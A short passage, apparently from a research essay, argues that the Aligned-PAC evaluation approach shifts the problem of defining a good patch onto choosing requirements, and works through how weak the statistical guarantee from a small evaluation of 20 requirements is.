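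Aligned-PAC therefore moves the problem of defining the target to the choice of requirements. This seems like an improvement to me because listing specific failures is easier than writing one formula for a good patch. Each requirement still needs sound labels, and developers who fix the failures and retake the exam need to draw new requirements.

Few evaluators will have 120 requirements to spare. With 20 requirements and 35 examples for each, a perfect result shows only, at 95% confidence, that at most 28% of such requirements fail by over 0.10.
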